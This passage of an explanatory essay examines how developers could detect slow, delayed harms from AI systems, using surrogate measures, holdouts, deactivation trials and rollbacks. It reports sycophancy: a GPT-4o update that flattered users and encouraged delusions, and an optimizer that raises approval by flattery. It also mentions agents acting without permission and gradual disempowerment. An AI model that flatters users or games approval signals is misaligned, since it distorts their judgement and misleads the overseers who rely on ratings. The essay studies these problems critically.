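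Suppose that on day 60 people with the usual adverts click on 20 in every 1,000, one-day users on 19, and the long-term group on 18. The changed adverts then reduce clicks by one per 1,000 immediately, and two months of seeing them reduces clicks by one more. An ordinary test would measure only the total drop of two per 1,000.

The tests that take an AI system away from students or doctors work like a post-period. The daily group is harder to reproduce, because someone who gets a chatbot for one day hasn't learned to use it. Comparing that group with long-term users would mix any harm from long-term use with the effects of greater experience.

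In ten studies of different changes, Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a smooth curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Analysts can use such a curve to estimate the final level before people reach it. If half the change happened in six weeks, for example, about 78% of it would happen within a 13-week study. But the method extrapolates a change that has already begun, so it would miss a harm that first appeared in month six.

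Each study usually took about three months. To avoid running one for every change, the team built a model that predicts the late effect from early measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked drove the change in habits. The team judged quality by how relevant an advert was and how good the page it linked to was. Google gave quality more weight in its advert auction and cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The team says the cut was good for both users and the business.

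This is a success for early measurement, though the account is Google's own. It depended on favourable conditions, since Google knew which late outcome it cared about, could record it automatically and had already run the long studies used to build the model. Even so, the team had few data points, several from similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The team also left out changes to the page's design because it found their effects much harder to predict.

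### What makes an early measure valid?

An early measurement used to predict a late outcome is a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid one. Let A record whether a person received the treatment, S the early measurement and Y the late outcome. Then S is a valid surrogate if

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

In words, once we know someone's early result, learning whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about how they will do later.

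Suppose that among pupils who score 70 on a quiz in week two, those with an AI tutor average 62 in the final exam and those without one average 68. The quiz then fails the criterion, because the tutor has affected exam results in a way that the quiz did not detect, perhaps by doing some of the pupils' thinking for them.

Any single early measurement is likely to miss something, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues combine many into a surrogate index. Analysts use older data on people whose late outcomes are known to fit a formula that predicts those outcomes from early measurements. They then apply the formula to both groups in a new experiment and take the difference between the average predictions as the estimated late effect. If past pupils scored half a point higher on the exam for each extra quiz point, and the AI tutor raises quiz scores by six points, the index predicts a three-point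 gain on the exam.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this method:

- Nothing else that affects the results differs systematically between the treated and untreated groups. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early measurements together meet Prentice's criterion, after allowing for what analysts knew about people beforehand.
- Early results predict late ones in the same way in the old data and in the new experiment.

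The criterion can fail even if the whole effect passes through the early measurements. Diligent pupils do well in both quizzes and exams, so a quiz point appears to raise exam scores more in older data than it really does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden common causes lead analysts to overestimate late effects. At worst, the early measure rises while the late outcome falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

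Adding more measurements makes the criterion more plausible, but an analyst can't confirm it from early data. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) calls the choice of surrogates the critical decision and says the assumption behind it is not testable. An analyst can check the criterion only by waiting for the late outcome and comparing it with what the early measurements predicted.

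### Netflix's 200 tests

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison at Netflix. It used a surrogate index to predict the 63-day results of 1,098 versions of the company's recommendation software from their first 14 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full results about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the predictions, 79% also qualified for launch on the 63-day data. They made up 65% of all the versions that qualified. None of the versions selected by the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

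The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive. Always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The index classified 86.5% of results as inconclusive, so if both shares are correct, it could have matched the 63-day results at most 92.5% of the time, below the reported 95%. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, and the 14 days used for the prediction made up 22% of that period.

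Netflix's early measurement was an early reading of the same outcome it wanted to predict. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that this approach is often hard to beat. But a developer can't take an early reading of a harm that takes 12 weeks to appear. It would have to find something else that predicts the harm, and the assumptions matter most in that case.

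The workshop's participants also agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between a short test and a long one. They thought published work exaggerates the risk of a reversal because reversals make better stories. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the opposite direction.

The known exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, so they are more relevant to AI than their number suggests. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group. A company that decided after three weeks would have rejected this improvement, and would probably have approved the opposite change. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a trashy video may be flattery, which people also like at first.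 These companies were also looking for lost business, so they would not have counted an effect as a reversal if it harmed users without driving them away.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

The best-known case of a misleading surrogate measure comes from medicine. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that people who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm. Drugs such as flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether they did in 1987.

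The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients taking them died. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a comparison of 755 patients taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, with 743 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm. A follow-up trial of another drug also ended early because of deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

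Extra beats were a warning sign in untreated patients, but the drugs could also provoke deadly rhythms in a way that a count of extra beats did not capture. Two patients with the same count therefore faced different risks if only one was taking the drug, which Prentice's criterion rules out. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that doctors already had reports of flecainide causing dangerous rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. For any surrogate, it is therefore worth asking how a treatment could do harm without changing the surrogate.

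CAST also shows the value of an untreated group. Some heart-attack patients die regardless of treatment, so a doctor who saw a patient's extra beats disappear would have had little reason to blame the drug for a death months later. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes CAST as disappointing and hugely influential. It may have been too influential, since *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result to heart conditions the trial never covered.

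### When does optimizing a surrogate ruin it?

A misleading surrogate is more likely to do damage with an AI optimizer than with the CAST drugs. The optimizer may try thousands of ways to raise its score, whereas the drugs were not designed by trial and error to lower a count of extra heartbeats.

Suppose a chatbot can please people by being helpful (h) or by flattering them (f). Early satisfaction is h + f, but flattery does harm later, so well-being after a year is h − f. All past versions flattered people slightly, with f = 1, and differed only in how helpful they were. In their data, well-being always equals satisfaction minus 2, so satisfaction looks like a perfect surrogate for well-being. An optimizer then raises satisfaction mostly through flattery, which is easier to increase, and produces a version with h = 5 and f = 10. Satisfaction is 15, so the formula predicts well-being of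 13, but actual well-being is −5.

The formula was accurate for every version the developer had seen. It failed because the optimizer changed something that had barely varied before. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training chatbots on immediate approval has the same weakness. They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals.

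This would be an improvement, but later outcomes can also become proxies. A chatbot could reduce regret by giving better advice or by convincing people that its bad advice was good. Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating users' psychological state from their messages and using the estimates in training. A developer who did this would need a separate measure of whether users were better off, because the system might have learned only to change how they write.

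Optimizing a surrogate can also work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company choosing which customers to target. After the first month, the researchers could not distinguish a surrogate index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue from the real result. A policy based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. Google also reports good results from using its model of advert quality to guide its system.

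In those cases the company was adjusting something whose effects it had already studied. A surrogate is also safer if the only practical way to raise it is to improve the thing it stands for. For example, a chatbot that merely gives answers can raise a student's homework grade more easily than their score on an unaided maths test. Developers can help keep a surrogate reliable by periodically running new long studies, particularly after a change unlike earlier ones. A chatbot trained to maximise approval meets few of these conditions, because it can change its wording and manner in many ways at once.

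### Early warnings proposed for AI

In 2026, researchers proposed several early indicators of harm from AI. They measure different things, but so far nobody has shown that any of them predicts later harm.

Mitchell and colleagues want to track changes in users' language over months. In their example, a person who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, but mentioning them once a week for ten weeks may be a sign of illness. Safety checks on each conversation separately can't distinguish these cases. The researchers suggest recording such signals over time and looking for the point at which a change speeds up.

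This is more a research programme than a finished tool. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a program estimating someone's mental state from text may give only a weak approximation unless researchers validate it properly. People also may not write about what troubles them. AI companies hold most of the long conversation histories needed for validation, and giving researchers access would raise serious privacy problems.

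Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested whether language models can detect signs of unhealthy emotional reliance on AI. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate such reliance, such as letting the AI judge one's feelings or claiming an exclusive bond with it. They then looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika. At least one appeared in 63.2% of them. Freely available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily, judged against human labels.

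The two behaviours the models missed entirely were compulsively returning to the AI and feeling no need to talk to other people. Both are close to the slow harms a developer would most want to catch. The researchers found few examples of either, because recognising them would have required following people across many sessions or knowing about their lives offline.

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. At least 60 of the 72 conversations that contained a warning behaviour showed no visible harm. Some of the harm may have had little to do with AI. In one of the 12 conversations, a man had turned to a chatbot after discovering that his wife had been unfaithful, and he was upset partly because the chatbot didn't seem to listen.

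A bigger problem is that the records cover too little time. Among the 63 people whose records included usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show whether reliance comes before harm, follows it or merely occurs alongside it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies that follow people forward in time.

Another approach is to study what people already complain about. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts about harm or worry caused by AI, which the researchers sorted into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones. In a check of 50 of these posts, 70% were about AI harm, so perhaps 170,000 of the 575,000 were not. General frustration was the largest category,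 at 45% of posts, and 14% described psychological distress.

This method can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. Posts about grief rose sharply when companies withdrew an AI companion or changed its personality. A satisfaction survey a week earlier would probably have missed the attachment behind that grief. Complaints about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released systems that could do more on a user's behalf.

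Complaints on Reddit can reveal only harm that people have noticed and connected with AI. Doctors who miss slightly more growths, or users who are content with their changed tastes, won't post about it. Reddit's users are also unusually young, male, American and well educated. And the number of complaints rises with the number of AI users, so a growing total doesn't show that the technology is becoming more harmful. Tracking complaints may help detect noticeable harms sooner, but it can't predict harms that haven't happened yet.

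To validate any of these indicators, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, record the indicator in the first month, and check a year later whether the versions that raised it also caused more harm. Following individuals would not be enough, because lonely people may show more signs of reliance and also do worse later for unrelated reasons. Each pair of versions would supply only one data point, as each three-month study did at Google. An early indicator can therefore save time on later releases, but only after year-long experiments on the first few. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for a company that wants to rely on surrogates.

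### Users held back for nine years

In a holdout, a company gives a product or change to nearly everyone but withholds it from a small random group. This lets the company release widely while it waits for late harm, because analysts can still compare users with the held-back group however long the harm takes to appear.

Facebook has maintained one of the largest held-back groups since 2013. When people open an account, it randomly assigns 0.5% of them to a group that sees almost no adverts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used this group to test whether years of advertising had made Facebook less valuable to its users. Facebook had 2.9 billion users at the time, so 0.5% was about 14.5 million people.

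In spring 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the group without adverts. They offered each person a sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month. They acted on a random 2% of the answers, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median price was $31.95 among people without adverts and $31.04 among people with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of $3.18, or about 10%. Among people who had been on Facebook longest, there was no clear difference between the two groups either, so there was no sign of slowly growing harm.

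People shown adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A company that used time as its measure of benefit would have concluded that adverts made the service noticeably worse, while users' own valuations suggested little change. Even after running an experiment for nine years, the company would still have to decide which outcome to look at.

The survey also excluded anyone the adverts had driven away, because it went only to people who had used Facebook within the past month. Those who remained may have been unusually tolerant of adverts. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The study gives good evidence that advertising did not greatly reduce Facebook's value to its remaining users, but it did not measure their mood, attention or spending.

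Still, because the company had kept the group, researchers could survey it in 2022 about a question of their own, without anyone having to plan the survey in 2013. This is a great advantage when a developer doesn't know what harm to expect.

Another Facebook holdout revealed a late reversal. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of users for whom the company switched off parts of its ranking system that demoted clickbait and similar material. After one month, these users were more active on most measures, and about 0.4% more posts appeared on their screens. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Even a three-month test before release might have led the company to choose the worse version, and the later decline was detected only because the company kept the group in place.

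A holdout helps analysts detect harm sooner after it appears, because they can immediately see whether a problem is more common among users than among similar people without the product. It does not make the harm itself appear sooner, and everyone outside the holdout remains exposed in the meantime. A holdout therefore works best alongside an exposure cap and is a weak replacement for one.

### Why holdouts are harder for AI

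Facebook could keep its adverts away from the people in its holdout, but an AI company can't stop people in its holdout from using a rival's chatbot. Suppose a late harm affects 20% of people without AI and 26% of people with it. If 60% of the holdout use a rival chatbot with the same fault, the harm will affect 23.6% of the holdout, and the measured gap between the groups will shrink from 6 points to 2.4. By the formula used earlier for rollout gates, each group then needs about 5,100 people instead of 770. A large company could run a study of that size, but most universities and hospitals could not.

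People who use no AI are also becoming rarer, and those who remain may be unusual. Some may distrust the technology or have jobs in which it helps little, so a comparison with ordinary users would also reflect those differences. People who stopped using AI last month aren't a clean comparison either, because their earlier use may still cause harm later. Even people who have never used a chatbot can lose out when others stop answering questions in public, and withholding AI from scattered individuals doesn't remove this interference.

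If a company updates its model often and keeps some users on last year's version, it can measure the combined effect of every change since then, but it can't tell which change was responsible. It also has to keep the old model running. As with long rollout tests, holding back a single lasting feature avoids both problems.

Withholding the product may also be wrong. Few people would object to seeing no adverts, but denying a pupil a useful tutor for three years is a much greater imposition, and keeping users on an old model may deprive them of safety improvements. The clickbait holdout left people with a worse service for two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that users did not know whether they were in the group without adverts, and such secrecy is harder to defend when the product gives personal advice.

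Withholding a product is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it does more good than harm, as with the drugs in CAST. A company can reduce the burden on the people held back by asking for consent, paying them or promising access after a fixed period. But each of these measures makes the group less like ordinary users, since the people who agree to wait are probably those who want the product least. The company should also decide beforehand what result would end the comparison early.

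### Two weeks without AI

If almost everyone has already been exposed to an AI system, researchers can ask existing users to stop using it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Both groups received similar requests and surveys, so differences between them are less likely to result from merely taking part. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

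The participants were not mainly looking for company. About 84% said that they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Even so, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group:

| Outcome | Effect during the two weeks | Effect two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Meeting people in person | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Not measured |
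| Feeling competent | No clear effect | +0.18 |
| Feeling free to make one's own choices | No clear effect | +0.18 |
| Mood | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| General well-being | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The figures are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.10 is small and would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Participants' descriptions suggest that loneliness fell because some people asked relatives for recipes, or talked over ideas with colleagues, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. Time spent working did not change noticeably.

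At the follow-up, both groups were free to use AI again, as in Google's post-period, so the remaining difference came from what they had done earlier. The gains in competence and freedom of choice appeared only then, so a study that ended on day 14 would have missed them. These gains could be delayed effects, chance findings among several outcomes, or a result of using AI less after the experiment, as the 14-day group reported doing. ChatGPT records showed no clear difference in use, but only about half of the participants shared them.

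People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, while how much they used it each day made no difference. That would fit a harm that builds up over months or years. But people weren't randomly assigned to join early, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

Several weaknesses could have affected results this small. Participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which may explain why 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was. Among those who finished, 19% of the 14-day group had used AI when they shouldn't have, which would make the benefit look smaller. Zhao and colleagues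 also changed their preregistered main analysis, though they report that the original approach gave similar estimates.

Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study left out people who depended on it too heavily to accept. Those may be the people a developer should worry about most. The finding is best treated as a plausible small effect that another team should try to reproduce.

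These experiments are still practical, because a company or university could run one every six months with new participants, without keeping anyone off the system for years. If the benefit of stopping grew from one round to the next, that would suggest that harm was building up among regular users.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. People who have just lost a helpful tool may feel worse for a week, which could hide a benefit of stopping or make the AI look better than it is. More seriously, comparing people who stop with people who continue can reveal only effects that change once the AI is gone. If years of use had permanently weakened people's friendships or skills, two weeks without it would not restore them, so both groups would have the same damage and the experiment would find no effect.

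## Can the harm be undone once it is seen?

A developer who discovers a late harm can withdraw the system or go back to an older version. This restores the software, often within a day, but doesn't reverse the effects on the people who used it. A doctor who has lost some skill doesn't regain it when the hospital uninstalls the AI, and a public forum doesn't regain the contributors who left.

After a rollback, harm may fade by itself, stay until somebody repairs it, or last permanently. Suppose three users, one for each case, carry 8 units of harm each on the day of the rollback. The first user's remaining harm halves every four weeks. The second user's harm falls by one unit for every ten hours of practice. The third user's harm stays at 8 units.

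| What the harm does | Example | Harm 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | An opinion shifted by a few conversations | 1 unit |
| Needs repair | A lost skill | 8 units without practice, 2 units after 60 hours of it |
| Lasts | A friendship ended on a chatbot's advice | 8 units |

On the day of the rollback, nobody could tell which users would need help, so a developer has to keep measuring users afterwards to find out.

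Lasting harm often consists of something a user has already done, which a later version of the AI can't undo. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some users had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and regretted it afterwards, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Harm can also persist after a rollback if it has spread to other systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, but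 Microsoft could not have removed the pattern from those models by fixing its own.

### April 2025: five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and released the update.

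The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the new version also supported users' delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

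OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

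The episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly correct a fault that shows in the first conversation and annoys people enough to complain. It is less reassuring about rollout gates, because the model passed the gate even though the flattery appeared almost immediately. The harm to users' judgement may have been slower. The test measured whether users liked the model, which was much the same thing the training had rewarded, so a longer test with the same measure might also have missed the problem. A milder form of flattery, pleasant enough that few people objected, could have stayed in the product for months.

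The speed of the release also mattered. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to all of them in about a day. If the update reached everyone and one in 100,000 took a step they couldn't reverse, the rollback came too late for 5,000 people.

### August 2025: users bring a model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

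*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some posts did both, and most did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what motivated vocal protesters but little about ChatGPT's users as a whole.

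Lai also argues that taking away people's choice turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. The evidence is that posts describing a loss of choice used the language of rights more often. This is a weak test, because complaining that a company took away your choice is already close to complaining about your rights.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. It also suggests that the protest over GPT-4o's withdrawal was a form of grief, not a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Lai's figures support this only in part, because some protesters had good reasons to want GPT-4o back, having built it into their businesses and lost it without notice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) likewise quotes users who missed a companion and others who thought the new model reasoned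 badly.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The users therefore brought back a model that its own developer considered worse in this respect. They were not blocking an emergency safety measure, however, because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 mainly as a better model.

In September 2025, OpenAI tried a partial correction by starting to switch some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This could reduce exposure to GPT-4o where the risk seemed greatest without removing the model, but the protesters objected to this too.

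On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Only subscribers, a minority of users, could choose it, so its share among them was higher. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by 2025, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. This time OpenAI did not reverse the retirement, although business and education customers could use GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

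By Wu's count, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default, so the protest delayed its removal by 190 days, about 27 weeks. A similar delay in removing a harmful system would add to S, the time needed to stop a release. If protests kept the capped release from the earlier example open for another 27 weeks, committed harm would rise from 8,500 cases to 22,000.

### How delayed harm could damage the means of correction

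The protests over GPT-4o fit a more general argument, which runs as follows:

1. Developers correct a faulty system with the help of users who rate it, reviewers who check it, and institutions that can refuse or withdraw it.
2. Long use shifts users' preferences, so they come to rate the faulty behaviour more highly.
3. Reviewers who rely on the system lose the skill to check it.
4. Institutions reorganise around the system, so withdrawing it becomes expensive.
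5. If the original harm appears slowly, these changes are far advanced before anyone recognises it.

If all five premises hold, the system is hardest to correct just when the harm comes to light. How much harder depends on the size of each change, and the evidence is better for some changes than for others.

Suppose a developer asks users to choose between an honest chatbot and a flattering one. Among new users, 45% prefer the flattering version, but among people who have used it for six months, 60% do. The flattering version loses with 48% of the vote if long-term users are a fifth of the voters, but wins with 54% if they are three-fifths. A developer who discovered the harm late and put the correction to a vote would lose, because the system would already have changed many voters' preferences.

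The best evidence on flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of cases when given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

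They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts.

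The study compared the flattering AI with a disapproving one, not a neutral one, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving AI persuading people to apologise. It also measured people's intentions after one exchange, not whether anyone made peace with a friend. Even so, people preferred flattery in all three experiments.

Sharma and colleagues found something similar in ordinary use. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk. Users who later regretted what they had done would have given those ratings before they regretted it.

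These studies show that people give some harmful behaviour higher ratings from the start, but not that those ratings rise further as people's preferences change, which is the argument's claim. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people came to like the warmer chatbots less, although they became sadder at parting from them. Users could therefore start to rate a fault lower while becoming more resistant to losing the product.

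Suppose an AI system gives 100 wrong answers a week and a reviewer catches 80 of them. If the reviewer becomes less skilled and catches only 60, undetected errors double from 20 to 40. Reported errors fall by a quarter, so the system appears to have improved, and a cap on observed harm would be less likely to trigger.

The trials of colonoscopy doctors and programmers make this loss of skill plausible. But the participants were not professional reviewers of AI systems, who may keep their skills by looking for errors every day.

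Kulveit and colleagues give the most ambitious version of the argument, which they call gradual disempowerment. People influence economies, governments and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need their work. A government that relies on income tax, for instance, has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, that reason would weaken.

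Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual safeguards can make matters worse. If people lose their wages, the government could support them, but they would then depend on a government that needed them less. Companies could also spend some of their AI profits on influencing the rules. People could lose control over society as a whole even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Some of the damage could come before exposure. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in skills that they believe AI will soon replace. A cap on the number of users would not prevent this, because the belief alone is enough to cause it.

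The closest existing case is states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Otherwise the argument rests on reasoning about incentives. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so the central change had not appeared in that measure. They propose tracking it alongside others, such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes. These measures would give warning before people lose political power.

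### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

Latency and detection lag determine how long people use a system before they learn that it is harmful. A school that discovers after one term that an AI tutor harms learning can return to its old lesson plans. After ten years, it may have no such plans and few teachers who have ever taught without the tutor. Gans's case for early adoption is strongest when a planner can reverse course, and a long delay makes reversal less likely.

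In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology becomes hard to control because everything else has adapted to it, even if no one has lost skill or judgement. The argument about the means of correction adds that the people who would have to decide on a correction might no longer want one or be able to recognise the need for it.

Collingridge thought people should put less faith in forecasting harm and more effort into keeping decisions easy to correct. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 was quick partly because the company still had a working earlier version. The equivalent for a hospital would be doctors who still regularly work without the AI.

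### Which replies have evidence?

One reply is that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus demonstrated this in *Memory* (1885), using lists of meaningless syllables. He learned each list until he could recite it, waited, and then learned it again. He measured the saving as

(first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

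After a month, relearning still took Ebbinghaus about a fifth less time than the original learning. But he tested only himself, and nonsense syllables have little in common with reading an X-ray, so a hospital can't use his figure to estimate how long retraining would take. The Norwegian colonoscopy study is more relevant, and it found no lasting fall in experienced doctors' detection after the AI was removed.

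Faster relearning only helps people who once had the skill. If relearning takes half as much practice, a doctor who first needed 200 supervised examinations would need 100 to regain the skill. A colleague who trained with the AI from the first day may still need all 200. Somebody also has to notice the loss and pay for the practice, and if a whole profession has lost the skill, there may be few people left to teach it.

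A broader reply is that people and institutions adapt. After its rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings were good. Most users also stopped using GPT-4o within months. But OpenAI had responded to the protests by improving its newer models' personality and letting users adjust how warm they were. It is therefore unclear how much of the change came from users adapting and how much from OpenAI fitting its models to preferences that GPT-4o had helped to form.

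For individuals, it is more encouraging that the small reduction in loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial outlasted the two weeks without AI.

The evidence for whole societies is historical. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects different outcomes in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

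Jedlička criticises the theory for counting only forces that make the problem worse. This is not quite fair, because Kulveit and colleagues consider regulation and redistribution before arguing that both could fail. His examples also give his case limited support, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is likely, but people could oppose a correction as easily as demand one. Jedlička suggests that those whose livelihoods depend on AI might organise to defend it, and the campaign for GPT-4o shows that users may do so too.

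The best-supported reply is that outsiders can measure harm that users do not report. Cheng and colleagues did this by comparing the models' answers with human judgements and testing how the answers affected people who liked them. They recommend that regulators require such audits before release. These audits do not require a long wait, because they test for a behaviour already known to mislead people, but they would be less useful for a harm nobody has thought to test for. Auditors should also keep a fixed set of human judgements from before the release, since AI advice could gradually change what people consider acceptable.

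Measuring a harm doesn't oblige anyone to correct it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will do enough on their own, because flattery brings users back. To be effective, an audit would need a regulator or customer who could act on it.

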